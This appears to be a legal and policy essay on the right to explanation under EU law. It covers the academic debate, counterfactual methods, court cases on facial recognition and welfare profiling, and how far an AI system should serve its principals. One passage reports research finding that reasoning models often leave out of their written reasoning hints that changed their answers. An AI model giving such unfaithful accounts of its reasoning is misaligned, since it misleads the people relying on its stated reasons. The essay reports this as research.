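The woman who came eleventh in a recruiter's search of public profiles is in a slightly better position. She can ask the company what data it holds about her, because this part of Article 15 doesn't depend on an automated decision. To get an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), she would have to show that the ranking was an automated decision and that it affected her significantly. Under Article 86, it would not matter that the recruiter had reviewed the ten names and chosen among them. But she would first have to find out about the search, and then persuade a court that she was subject to a decision even though the recruiter never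 contacted her.

The traveller who spent the night at the airport can't use either right. The booking agent handled no data about her, and booking flights is not on the AI Act's list.

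## Whether a right to explanation protects the people it is meant for

Critics have argued that European law never created a right to explanation, that the explanations people get are of little use, and that the right does not help those who know least about the systems affecting them. Each criticism could be true without the others. For example, the right might exist but be useless, or it might help loan applicants but not bystanders.

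### Did the law create it?

In 2016 Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to have algorithmic decisions explained. Newspapers and a British parliamentary committee repeated the claim. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that the claim was based on a misreading.

Wachter and colleagues distinguished between explaining how a system works and explaining one of its decisions. A credit agency can describe its system before anyone applies, by listing the kinds of data it uses and what a bad score may lead to. It can tell a particular applicant which of her data counted, and how much, only after it has scored her. Wachter and colleagues accepted that people are entitled to the general description, which they called a "right to be informed", but denied that people could demand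 an explanation of a particular decision.

The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in recital 71, in its non-binding preamble. The drafting history suggests this was deliberate, because the European Parliament wanted the right in the binding text and the member states proposed putting it in the preamble. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to inform people when collecting their data, before there is any decision to explain.

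Article 15 was harder to dismiss as a basis for a right to explanation, since a person can use it at any time, including after a refusal. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that it repeats the words of Articles 13 and 14 and refers to "envisaged consequences", which sounds like a forecast. They admitted that the wording alone could not settle the matter. But most countries had read the similar right in the 1995 directive as covering only how a system works, not individual decisions, and Wachter and colleagues expected Article 15 to be read the same way.

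In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) argue that Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR contain a right to explanation, whatever it is called. They say the information has to be meaningful to the person it concerns, who usually has no technical training. It should at least let her use her other rights, for instance by showing whether she has a discrimination claim.

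They also challenged the distinction between the system and the decision. Most machine learning models always give the same result for the same data, so anyone who fully understood the model and knew an applicant's data could work out her result. That is correct, but companies don't give full descriptions, and the short accounts they do give can describe the system truthfully without telling an applicant why she was refused.

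In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017), Malgieri and Comandé defended a right to "legibility", meaning that people should be able to see how an algorithm uses their data and understand what they see. They also argued for a broad reading of Article 22 that would cover decisions with only nominal human involvement, and effects such as price discrimination.

In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union largely agreed with the defenders of the right. It found in Article 15 "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result, which leaves little of the distinction that Wachter and colleagues had drawn. It used recital 71 to interpret the article, which they had said was permissible, but reached the opposite conclusion. It also argued from the different translations of "meaningful", as Selbst and Powles had in 2017. Loredan (2026),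 in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, writes only that the judgment "arguably confirmed" the right, but it is hard to see how a company could still deny it when a decision falls under Article 22.

Wachter and colleagues also correctly predicted that any right to explanation would cover a narrow range of decisions, because Article 22 applies only to fully automated decisions with significant effects. The German and Austrian rulings of 2026 depended on those requirements.

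Some also worried that nobody would use the right. Lawyers had almost never litigated the equivalent rule in the 1995 directive, according to *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) calls that rule a dead letter. People have since used the right in credit scoring cases, where CK, OQ and the claimants from Dresden have all obtained rulings from high courts.

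### The company chooses the explanation

In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) think that the search for a right to explanation might distract people from better remedies. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which lawmakers entitle people to information and assume that fair treatment will follow. They compare this with consent, which people routinely give without real choice. They also point out that transparency rights in finance and credit have not necessarily brought justice or effective remedies.

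They also object that data protection gives rights to individuals, while algorithms often harm groups. Suppose a formula deducts points from everyone in certain postcodes, where most residents belong to one ethnic minority. Each resident could receive a letter correctly explaining that her address lowered her score. She could not tell from the letter alone that the formula treats the minority worse, because she would need to compare her result with other people's. The letter could still give a consumer organisation or a journalist a reason to make that comparison.

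*A Procedural Sedative* (Metikoš, 2025) argues that the judgment in CK's case makes it more likely that people will receive a polite letter that ends the matter. The company writes the explanation, decides what to include, and would rather not be held responsible for a mistake. Research on procedural justice finds that people value being informed and heard even if it doesn't change the outcome. That could be a benefit, since it is unpleasant to be refused without an explanation. But a clear and friendly letter may also persuade someone to accept a refusal that she ought to contest.

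Metikoš says that people now have a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. This is a little overstated, since a false explanation breaks the law, but the applicant may have to rely on a regulator to discover that an explanation is false. Metikoš expects overworked regulators to be slow, which would help a company that wants to delay.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) concerns explanations produced after the fact for models too complex to read directly. These can work well between people who want the same thing. A doctor who asks why software flagged a scan and the engineer who answers both want the diagnosis to be right. A lender and an applicant it has refused have different interests. Different explanation methods, and different settings of the same method, can give different reasons for the same refusal, so the lender can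 choose the one least likely to cause trouble without making anything up.

### The smallest change that would have helped

Counterfactual explanations were meant to avoid some of these difficulties. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell still held that the GDPR contained no binding right to explanation, but they proposed counterfactual explanations that companies could give without revealing how their models work. The aim was to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or change something to get a better result next time.

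The method looks for the smallest change to a person's data that would have produced the result she wanted. Call her data *x*, the model *f* and the desired result *y′*. The computer searches for altered data *x′* that minimise

λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first part is large when the altered data give a result far from the desired one, and the second is large when the altered data are far from her real data. The number λ sets the weight of the first part, and the method raises λ until the result is close enough to the desired one.

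The result then depends on how the method measures distance. Years at an address and missed payments have different units, so the method divides each change by the typical spread of that item in the data, which is the median distance of people's values from the median. A change therefore counts as smaller when people differ more on that item.

The applicant with 550 points needed 575, and would have passed either without her missed payment or with five more years at her address. Each change's distance is its size divided by the typical spread, and she is told about the change with the smaller distance. If the typical spread is one missed payment and four years, the distances are 1 and 1.25, so she is told about the missed payment. If the agency uses data from a region where the spread in years is ten, the second distance falls to 0.5 and she is told about her address instead, although neither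 her data nor the formula has changed.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan made a more general version of this objection in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). How much people differ on some item is a poor guide to how hard it would be for one of them to change it. They also questioned the assumption that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do without altering anything else. If a lender tells a man that he needs a higher income, he may take a better-paid job and then lose points for having only just started it. The model may also have changed by the time he applies again. To find out which change would be easiest for him, the lender would have to learn more about his life than he might want to share.

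These are serious problems if the explanation is meant as advice, but they matter less to someone who wants to find an incorrect entry and contest the decision. Giving her several counterfactuals, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested, would make it more likely that one of them mentions the incorrect entry, though the agency would still choose which ones to include.

### Explanations that don't match the model

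Anyone with access to the model can easily test a counterfactual by entering the altered data and seeing whether the result changes. Some other methods build a simpler model that imitates the complex one and then explain the simpler model. Edwards and Veale saw an advantage in this, since a company need not disclose the original. But the simpler model may not match the original for the applicant who is asking.

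Metikoš cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who would call such accounts approximations instead of explanations, and he points out that they can contradict one another. Like Rudin, he would prefer companies to use simple models that people can read directly when a lot is at stake. A formula with three numbers, for example, needs no approximation. Whether a lender would lose much accuracy by using a simple model depends on its data, and neither the GDPR nor the Court requires the lender to find out.

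Language models can also write an account of their own reasoning, but that account may leave out something that changed the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looking at cases in which the hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old, so the figures may not hold for current ones. But if a lender uses a language model to assess applications and forwards its stated reasons, an applicant could spend months contesting a reason that played no part in her refusal.

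### Finding mistakes

The Court's reasoning assumes that people who understand a decision are better able to contest it. But someone can understand a model and still not notice its mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw how a simple model reached its estimate, while others saw only the estimate or were given a more complicated model. Those who saw how the simple model worked were better at predicting what it would do. But they did not make better use of its advice, and they were worse at correcting its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at.

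These participants were using the model, and nobody had refused them anything. A loan applicant knows her own payment history and has a strong reason to read the letter carefully, so she may do better.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) used a questionnaire and interviews to study what legal experts thought of explanations of a credit decision. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought information was missing. If legal experts struggle, most applicants probably will too. But the study collected opinions and didn't measure whether anyone found an error.

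A better test would follow people a lender had actually refused, give only some of them an explanation, and count how many errors each group got corrected. Neither study did this, so they can't show how often the right works as the Court intends.

The court cases are slightly encouraging. Dun & Bradstreet's answer to CK and SCHUFA's table of scores for the man in the Dresden case were poor explanations, but each showed that something needed explaining. However, it took a court to address the problem, and most people refused a phone contract will not go to court.

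### People the right doesn't reach

The argument that the right fails those furthest from a system has several premises, and some are stronger than others:

1. To have a decision about her explained, a person must ask.
2. She will ask only if she knows or suspects that a system has assessed her.
3. She must ask the company that owes her the answer.
4. There must be a decision about her that affected her significantly, and she may have to prove it.
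5. The further people are from a system, the less likely they are to meet these conditions.

It follows that the right protects people less the further away they are.

Premise 1 needs a qualification, because companies must give some information without being asked. But they must do so before any decision is made, so a person normally has to ask about her own result.

Premise 2 is true, but a suspicion is enough to act on, because anyone can write to a company and ask whether it holds data about them and uses it to make automated decisions. This is practical with credit agencies, because there are few of them and most people can find their names. It is hopeless with recruitment software, because any of thousands of firms might have used it to search public profiles.

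OQ's case made credit agencies answerable for scores that banks rely on heavily, so premise 3 is less of an obstacle than it was. An applicant may still not know which agency supplied her score unless the lender tells her or she finds the enquiry in her credit file.

Premise 4 causes the most problems. It is the main obstacle for the woman who came eleventh in a recruiter's search, even if she finds out about the search. Someone who lives in a heavily patrolled district may have police outside her door every evening, but the software has made no decision about her, only a prediction about the district.

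Premise 5 is only a tendency. Holmen found out what ChatGPT was generating about him because he happened to type in his own name, and a newspaper may report on a system that the people affected hadn't noticed. Still, a bystander usually gets no notice like the letter sent to a refused applicant.

The conclusion therefore holds in most cases. The right still has value, since a refused applicant can use it even if her neighbour can't. Some of the people it misses may also have suffered little harm. Someone a recruiter never messaged, for example, may have lost very little. But the residents of the patrolled district may have more to complain about than a man who can't get a phone contract, so how directly people deal with a system is a poor measure of how much it harms them.

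Other laws apply more broadly. American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, whether or not software made the decision. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the American consumer finance regulator told lenders in 2022 and 2023 that they could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to explain a refusal. The regulator withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the law still requires lenders to give reasons. Colorado will require explanations of "consequential decisions" from January 2027.

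The modernised Convention 108, a Council of Europe data protection treaty, is broader in another way. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, it lets people ask for the reasoning behind data processing whose results are applied to them, even if the processing is not fully automated or has no significant effect on them. The woman who came eleventh would have a better case under that wording, because her ranking is a result that was applied to her, but she would still have to know whom to ask.

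People who never ask for an explanation may still benefit from the right to one. Loredan connects the right to Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires companies to build data protection into their systems. A company that might have to explain any of its decisions has a reason to choose a model it understands, and it may then discover faults before anybody complains, which would help everyone the model assesses. But the company could also keep a model it doesn't understand and buy a tool that generates explanations, and then people who never ask for one gain nothing.

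### Acting for oneself in an institution

So far the right has been judged by whether it gets mistakes corrected. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, gives a moral defence of the right that requires more than correcting mistakes. On her view, people have a right when protecting a weighty and widespread interest against a standing threat requires limiting what decision-makers may do, and the burden of those limits is tolerable.

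The interest she has in mind is "informed self-advocacy", which includes being able to present one's interests and values to the people who decide, and to adapt one's behaviour to the rules. This matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid and where others have power over them, such as schools, employers, public offices and lenders.

People who can't find out an institution's rules can't plan around them or object to them. Opaque software creates this problem for everybody subject to it, including those it treats well, because they don't know what might count against them next time. Only the institution can remedy this. Vredenburgh concludes that it owes people an explanation of how its rules led to a result and of what justifies those rules.

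Vredenburgh's argument would give CK more than she won in court. Under the GDPR, Dun & Bradstreet must tell her how it used her socio-demographic data. Vredenburgh's argument would also require the company to explain why such data should affect whether someone gets a phone contract. The GDPR gives CK no clear claim to that second explanation, which she would need in order to argue that the rule itself is unfair.

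The defence also holds against much of what Edwards and Veale say. An explanation can be worth having even if the refusal was correct, because the applicant can then decide how to respond. The same argument applies to a human official who turns someone away without giving a reason.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg argue that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation. Those kinds include the explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, which is roughly what CK wanted.

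Explanations may not be necessary to protect people. An independent inspector who checked thousands of credit scores could probably find more errors than the applicants could, and none of them would need to understand the formula. If people mainly want correct treatment, they might reasonably prefer the inspector. Vredenburgh's best reply is that an inspector can't speak for an applicant on everything. The inspector can see that the formula deducted 30 points for a missed payment, but may not know that the debt belonged to someone else with the same name. The inspector also can't decide for the applicant whether to move house, wait, or look for another lender.

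The harm that explanations can do is a harder problem. A bank that explains exactly how it detects fraud helps the fraudsters. If it may use only rules that it can state and outsiders can check, it also has to give up patterns that nobody has managed to put into words. Experienced loan officers have the same difficulty when they sense that something is wrong with an application but can't say what. The more a good decision depends on things nobody could list in advance, the more accuracy a bank may lose if its explanations must be verifiable. This seems a good reason to expect less detail in some cases, but a weak one for refusing to explain a simple score for a contract worth €10 a month.

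### Whether the argument reaches bystanders

Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation can apply to people who never signed up for anything. It is strongest where people have no choice, and bystanders have less choice than customers. But it also requires that someone have power over the bystander and that there be rules she could respond to if she knew them, and these conditions are harder to meet.

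The woman who came eleventh meets both conditions fairly well. Recruiters have power over people looking for better jobs, and she could change her public profile if she knew what the search tool looked for. A published description of the criteria would be enough, even without an explanation of her own result, and she could read it without knowing that a particular search had taken place.

The residents of the patrolled district have an even stronger claim to know why the police use arrest records to decide where to patrol. They can't do much to adapt, because the software counts arrests across the whole area. But they can object to the rule, and to do that they need to know the reasons for it more than how it works.

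Lazar starts from power rather than individual interests. According to MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, he argues that people in general must be able to know how governing power is used and to challenge it if necessary. Opaque computer systems threaten to make this impossible. This kind of explanation is owed to the public, so the residents would not have to show that the police had made a decision about any of them individually. It also suits the group harms that Edwards and Veale describe, which are hard to see from a single case.

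Neither argument helps the traveller who spent the night at the airport much. The passenger whose AI agent took the last seat does not govern her, and she would gain little from learning how the agent found the flight so quickly. The airline does have power over her, because it decides how seats are sold after a cancellation and whether agents may hold several at once. She could fairly ask it to publish and defend those rules. But she wanted the agent to leave her the seat, or at least to consider her before taking it, and an explanation would give her neither.

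## Protection that does not depend on the affected person asking

In December 2017 Edward Bridges walked past a marked police van in a Cardiff shopping street. By his account, which the police did not dispute, a camera scanned his face and software compared it with the faces of people South Wales Police were looking for. The software found no match and deleted the measurements of his face at once, so nobody had made a decision about him that he could ask the police to explain.

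The law can protect people like Bridges without waiting for them to ask. It can require an operator to put up notices or to assess the risks before starting, let organisations sue, or ban a practice altogether.

### Notices

The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes about 50 facial recognition operations in 2017 and 2018, in which the police may have scanned around 500,000 faces. The watchlists contained between 400 and 800 people, so nearly everyone scanned was of no interest to the police.

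The police announced each operation on Facebook and Twitter, put large notices on the vans and about 100 metres away from the cameras, and handed out cards. But Bridges said he saw no sign until he was close to the van, and the Court of Appeal thought it reasonable to suppose that many of the people scanned did not know about it. Even someone who reads a sign in time can avoid the cameras only by taking another street.

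Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, a deployer must tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. They don't have to ask for this notice, as they do for an explanation under Article 86. The woman who came eleventh in a recruiter's search of public profiles would learn of the search this way, though again only if it led to a decision about her.

The notice doesn't have to include the system's result or an explanation of how the system works. When the police use such a system, a separate directive applies, which lets them withhold information to protect an investigation.

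Article 50 of the Act comes closer to helping passers-by. It requires deployers of systems that read people's emotions, or sort them into categories by their faces or bodies, to inform everyone exposed to the system, whether or not anyone makes a decision about them. There is again an exception for detecting crime.

### Assessing the risks first

Unlike a notice, which relies on the passer-by to act, an impact assessment puts the work on the operator. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to carry one out before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. Its three examples are automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions, large-scale use of sensitive or criminal data, and large-scale monitoring of public places.

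The controller must describe what it plans to do, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, and list the risks and how it will address them. If the risk would still be high, the controller must consult the supervisory authority before going ahead.

The controller must seek the views of data subjects or their representatives only "where appropriate", and may protect commercial interests, public interests and security. A company can fairly easily ask its employees about a new monitoring system. Asking everyone who might walk past a camera is harder, although a residents' association or a civil liberties group could speak for some of them.

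The police come under separate rules with a similar duty to assess risks but no duty to ask the public. The South Wales assessment mentioned public engagement and said the police had taken every opportunity to demonstrate the technology, which is different from asking people whether they wanted it.

The Court of Appeal found that assessment deficient. The police had assumed that their use of the cameras respected the right to private life, but their rules left officers too free to choose whom to look for and where. One watchlist category, people about whom the police wanted intelligence, could cover anyone of interest to them. The documents included little about where the cameras could be used beyond the fact that the police had used them at all kinds of events. Because the police overlooked these problems in the assessment, they also failed to address the resulting risks.

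The police had also breached a British duty to consider how their policies might affect people of different races and sexes. They had assessed this once, in April 2017, and never tested the software for bias. An officer later reviewed 290 alerts and saw no sign of bias. False alerts made up 66% of the alerts for men and 82% of those for women. The rate was higher for women partly because the software kept confusing them with two people on the watchlist with very generic features.

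These percentages can't show whether the software was biased, because nobody knew how many men and women had passed the cameras without causing an alert. The police had deleted those scans to protect people's privacy. The court accepted this but held that the software still needed testing. The manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data for commercial reasons, but the court said this did not excuse the police from their own duty. It also noted that there was no clear evidence of bias.

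EU law now makes such tests easier. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council added to the AI Act in 2026, lets deployers, under strict conditions, use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, but it expressly doesn't oblige them to do so.

Article 27 of the AI Act also requires an assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights. This requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must say which groups of people the system is likely to affect, what harm it could do to them, how humans will oversee it and how people can complain. An ordinary company that uses AI to recruit staff doesn't have to do this. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of the people affected, but the article doesn't require it.

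### Organisations that sue

Bridges won on the points above but lost his argument that the scanning was disproportionate. The Court of Appeal weighed the benefits to the public, including those the police only hoped for, against the effect on Bridges alone, which it considered negligible. His lawyer wanted the judges to count everyone else the cameras had scanned. They replied that his claim was about what the police had done to him on two occasions. They added that a negligible effect does not carry more weight when it happens to many people, because weighing it is not a matter of "simple multiplication".

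This is partly right. Making half a million people each wait one second longer at a crossing is not as bad as one wrongful arrest. But mass scanning also does some harm that no single scan would. If the police can identify anyone in any street, people may stay away from demonstrations. The court accepted that it may be right to consider everyone affected when somebody challenges a general policy or a law.

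That is what several Dutch organisations did with SyRI, a system for finding fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how it worked. Public bodies such as a city council and the tax authority asked the minister for social affairs to combine their records on a neighbourhood. A foundation replaced the names with codes and ran the records through a risk model, which gave points for each warning sign and more points for less likely signs. The foundation then restored the names of people who scored above a threshold and sent their data to government analysts, who decided whom to report as worth investigating.

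The law allowed 17 categories of data, including debts, education, housing and benefits, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify. A risk report could stay in a register for two years. The government announced each project in its official gazette but did not have to tell people that it had processed their data or reported them.

Two writers joined the organisations as claimants. The court rejected their claims because they could not show that SyRI had processed their data. The government did not have to tell people when it had. Four organisations could sue without showing this, because Dutch law lets associations and foundations defend the interests of the people they represent. One of them, Privacy First, acts for everyone in the Netherlands.

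The court accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to interfere with people's private lives, and it did not rule out risk profiles in general. But the government kept the risk model secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour to it. As a result, people could not defend themselves against a report, and the court could not check the government's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree. The court also saw a risk that the model would link fraud to low income or an immigration background. It held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life and had no binding effect.

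The court refused the organisations' requests to order the government to disclose the risk models and destroy all the data. Still, OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls the ruling a clear victory, especially for residents of the poor neighbourhoods that SyRI targeted, though most of them had probably never heard of the case.

The GDPR allows this kind of lawsuit but doesn't guarantee it. Under Article 80, anyone can ask a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them, as Holmen did with noyb. Each member state decides whether such organisations may also act without being asked. In 2022 the Court of Justice held, in vzbv's case against Meta, that an organisation acting without being asked can identify a group of people whose rights the processing may affect, instead of naming a particular victim.

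A separate EU directive requires every member state to let approved organisations sue businesses on behalf of consumers, including for breaches of the GDPR and the AI Act. It would not have helped against SyRI, because a welfare authority is not a business. It is unclear whether the directive protects a passer-by filmed by a shop's camera, since she may not be a consumer of anything the shop sells.

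### Operators that assess themselves

One objection to impact assessments is that the operator writes them. The operator has usually decided that it wants the system, and may already have paid for it, before listing the reasons against using it. The people who bear the risk may never see the assessment, because the GDPR doesn't require the operator to publish it.

The Dutch case gives this objection some support. The government had assessed the SyRI law once, before the GDPR applied, and argued that it did not need to assess each project. The Hague District Court was not convinced, particularly because there had been only five projects since the law took effect. Each public body checked whether it needed to hand over its own records, but no independent body looked at what would happen when the records were combined. An advisory group reviewed each project, but its members came from authorities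 that also wanted to catch fraud.

The usual reply is that the operator knows the system best. An outside assessor would have to get most of the facts from the operator anyway. Making the operator write them down also gives a regulator or judge something to check. In Cardiff, the police's own documents helped show that they had no proper limits on whom they could look for. An operator that has to put its reasons in writing may also drop a bad plan before anyone else hears of it, though such cases are hard to count because they leave little trace.

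This reply is only convincing if somebody checks. Courts examined the police assessment because Bridges sued, supported by the civil liberties organisation Liberty, and the Dutch one because several organisations sued. Assessments that end up in court may well be worse than average, so these two cases can't show how good the rest are. The Court of Appeal also didn't set a high standard for the content. It rejected some of the criticisms because the police had acknowledged that the cameras would scan large numbers of people and might seem intrusive.

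A reasonable compromise is to let the deployer write the assessment but have someone else review it. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, the deployer must send its results to a market surveillance authority, a public body that enforces the Act, but doesn't have to wait for approval. Public bodies other than police and border authorities must also put a summary in an EU database. Requiring approval in advance would be safer but slow, and no authority could examine every credit scoring system properly. Advance approval makes more sense for the few uses that could do the most damage, and the Act requires it for live face recognition by the police.

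### Bans

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin took the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel and identified him in less than two days, although the pictures didn't give his name. They arrested him at an underground station a week after his protest. By his account, they told him that face recognition cameras had found him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for not notifying the authorities of a protest that involved a "quickly (de)assembled object".

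In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. Glukhin had trouble proving that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The Court accepted his account because nothing else explained how the police had identified him so quickly, and the government never denied it.

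The Court held that live face recognition requires the highest level of justification. The police had used it against a man who had protested peacefully and committed at most a minor offence, and this could discourage others from protesting. But the Court considered only his case and did not decide whether face recognition is acceptable in general. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, likewise reads the judgment as treating the technology as highly intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights. The ruling probably changed little in Moscow. Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, and by that year the city had more than 220,000 cameras with live face recognition.

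A court can condemn what happened to Glukhin only after it has happened, and only if he sues. A ban applies from the start and protects people who never find out that they needed it. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to:

- search for particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
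- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes

Even then, a member state must first have passed a law that allows it. The police need to complete a rights assessment and get permission from a court or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. They may look only for people they have named. The cameras still scan everyone else who walks past, and the law protects them by limiting how often the police may do this.

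Police in the EU could not lawfully have used live face recognition to find Glukhin for a minor offence. The AI Act does not ban them from searching stored photographs, which is how he thought they had first identified him, but it treats such searches as high-risk and sets conditions on them. The ban on live face recognition covers only law enforcement, so a supermarket that scans its customers for known shoplifters has to comply with the GDPR instead.

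The ban on collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database is simpler. It has no exception for the police, and it applies whether or not people know their faces are in the database. But regulators still have to enforce it, and those in Europe have had little success collecting their fines from Clearview.

A ban can also require a developer to consider strangers before it releases a product. The 2026 ban on fake nudes covers more than apps made for that purpose. According to the European Parliament and Council, a developer also breaks it by releasing a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such pictures, unless it has taken reasonable steps to prevent this. For example, it could train the model to refuse such requests or filter its output. The woman in the photograph doesn't have to do anything, or even know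 that someone tried to make a fake nude of her.

The ban on fake nudes took effect only on 2 December 2026, and people will have to wait another year for the notices and rights assessments.

| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on indiscriminate face collection and most live face recognition by police | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on fake nudes made without consent | 2 December 2026 |
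| Notice under Article 26(11) and rights assessment under Article 27 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| The same duties for other older systems | Only after a significant change to their design |

The exception for older systems depends on when the first copy of a model went on sale or into use, as the European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble to the 2026 amendments. The exception could therefore still cover a credit scoring system that a bank buys in 2029, as long as the same model was lawfully on the market before December 2027 and its design hasn't changed.

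### People the system has no data about

The residents of a heavily patrolled district are a hard test for these rules. This is especially true of a woman who has never been arrested, because software that uses only district arrest totals has no data about her.

The AI Act gives her little protection. It bans software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits, but this software makes predictions about places. The Act's list of high-risk police systems also focuses on tools that assess individuals, so the police probably don't owe her a notice or a rights assessment.

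Data protection law gives her slightly more protection. The police need personal data to count the arrests, and they must assess that processing if it is risky enough. The assessment must set out the risks to data subjects, and she is not one, but the measures they plan must take into account the rights of "other persons concerned", which could include her. The police still have a lot of freedom to decide how much to consider her, and she has no obvious way to complain if they ignore her.

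The Hague District Court considered a similar problem, because the government had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The claimants argued that if investigators look for fraud only in certain neighbourhoods, they will find more of it there, which seems to confirm the residents' bad reputation. This would harm even residents whom SyRI never reported. The court did not consider targeting such districts always wrong, but it took the danger of bias seriously. It also noted that the right to private life includes some protection against stigma. A resident whose data is not in a system could try to build on that, although the people SyRI processed did have data in it.

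Discrimination law may suit her better, because it doesn't depend on data about her. Under the duty that South Wales Police breached, a British public authority must investigate whether a policy could put people of a particular race or sex at a disadvantage, even if the policy looks neutral. That could cover patrols concentrated in a district where an ethnic minority lives. But the duty concerns how an authority decides, so the police could consider the effects properly and still send the patrols. It also doesn't cover poverty, which may be what the residents have in common.

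A Bulgarian case shows that discrimination law can protect even someone outside the minority. An electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, compared with below two metres in other districts, supposedly to stop people tampering with them. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that a non-Roma shopkeeper in the district could rely on the EU's ban on ethnic discrimination in services, whatever the company knew about her, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours.

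Other groups have less protection. Suppose a bank analyses its customers' accounts, concludes that people in one town are unprofitable, and closes its only branch there. A woman in the town who has never been a customer now has to travel 30 kilometres to see a bank clerk. The customers could have objected to the analysis, but even if they had all agreed to it, they could not have agreed on her behalf.

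If most people in the town belong to an ethnic minority, she might have a discrimination claim like the shopkeeper's. If they are just old or poor, she probably has none under EU law, which bans age discrimination at work but not in banking. The AI Act bans some scoring of groups by behaviour or characteristics when it leads to unjustified treatment. But a bank can give an ordinary business reason for closing a branch that loses money, and it could have made the same decision without AI.

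## Four accounts of whose interests an AI should serve

The bank that closed the town's only branch probably broke no law. But if an AI system had analysed the accounts and recommended the closure, its developer would have had to decide whether the system should consider the effect on a woman who was never a customer.

There are at least four possible answers. An AI could serve its principals and leave it to the law to protect everyone else (loyalty). It could serve its principals but refuse to wrong other people (limited loyalty). It could count everybody's interests equally (impartial weighing). Or it could follow principles that people could justify to everyone it affects (justifiability).

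### A parcel that arrives first

Suppose a courier's van sets out with 201 parcels. One contains €30 worth of fresh fish, which will spoil unless it arrives by ten. The courier will make one early delivery a day for whoever asks first, and the buyer's AI assistant can ask. The detour would slightly delay the other 200 parcels, and each recipient would pay €1 to avoid the delay. The assistant can therefore save its user €30 at a total cost of €200 to strangers.

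It matters that the strangers lose time, because nobody gains the time they lose. If they each had to pay a shop €1 more instead, the shop would gain the €200 they lost, and anyone adding up the effects on everybody would have to count that gain too.

### Loyalty

On the loyalty account, an AI should do what its principals want within the law. Strangers get the protection the law provides and any more that the principals choose to add. The assistant may ask for the early delivery because it is legal and benefits the user.

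The best argument for loyalty is that a legislature can weigh everyone's interests in public, and voters can replace it if it does this badly. A company that trains its AI to protect strangers beyond what the law requires imposes its moral views on millions of users who never voted for it. A loyal assistant is also predictable. And few people would have blamed the user if he had phoned the courier himself.

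The main objection is that the law has gaps, and many of them leave bystanders unprotected. The stranded airline passenger has no claim at all, and the people in Clearview's database have got little from their claims. Lawmakers also wrote many rules with human limits in mind. A person who rang the courier every morning would get tired or embarrassed, but an assistant can ask every courier every day. A legislature can respond, but usually only after people have been harmed for some time.

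How much loyalty harms strangers also depends on what the AI is aligned with. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes between a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. The man with the fish may have told his assistant to get the parcel there by ten. If it follows only that instruction, it will ask the courier. If it follows his values, it might first check whether he minds holding up 200 people, and perhaps he does. Following his values is an easy way to protect strangers, but they would get only as much consideration as he is willing to give.

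### What a developer owes its users

An AI's principals can also disagree with one another. For example, the developer of the parcel assistant might earn a commission from a slower, more expensive courier, and so profit from steering users to it.

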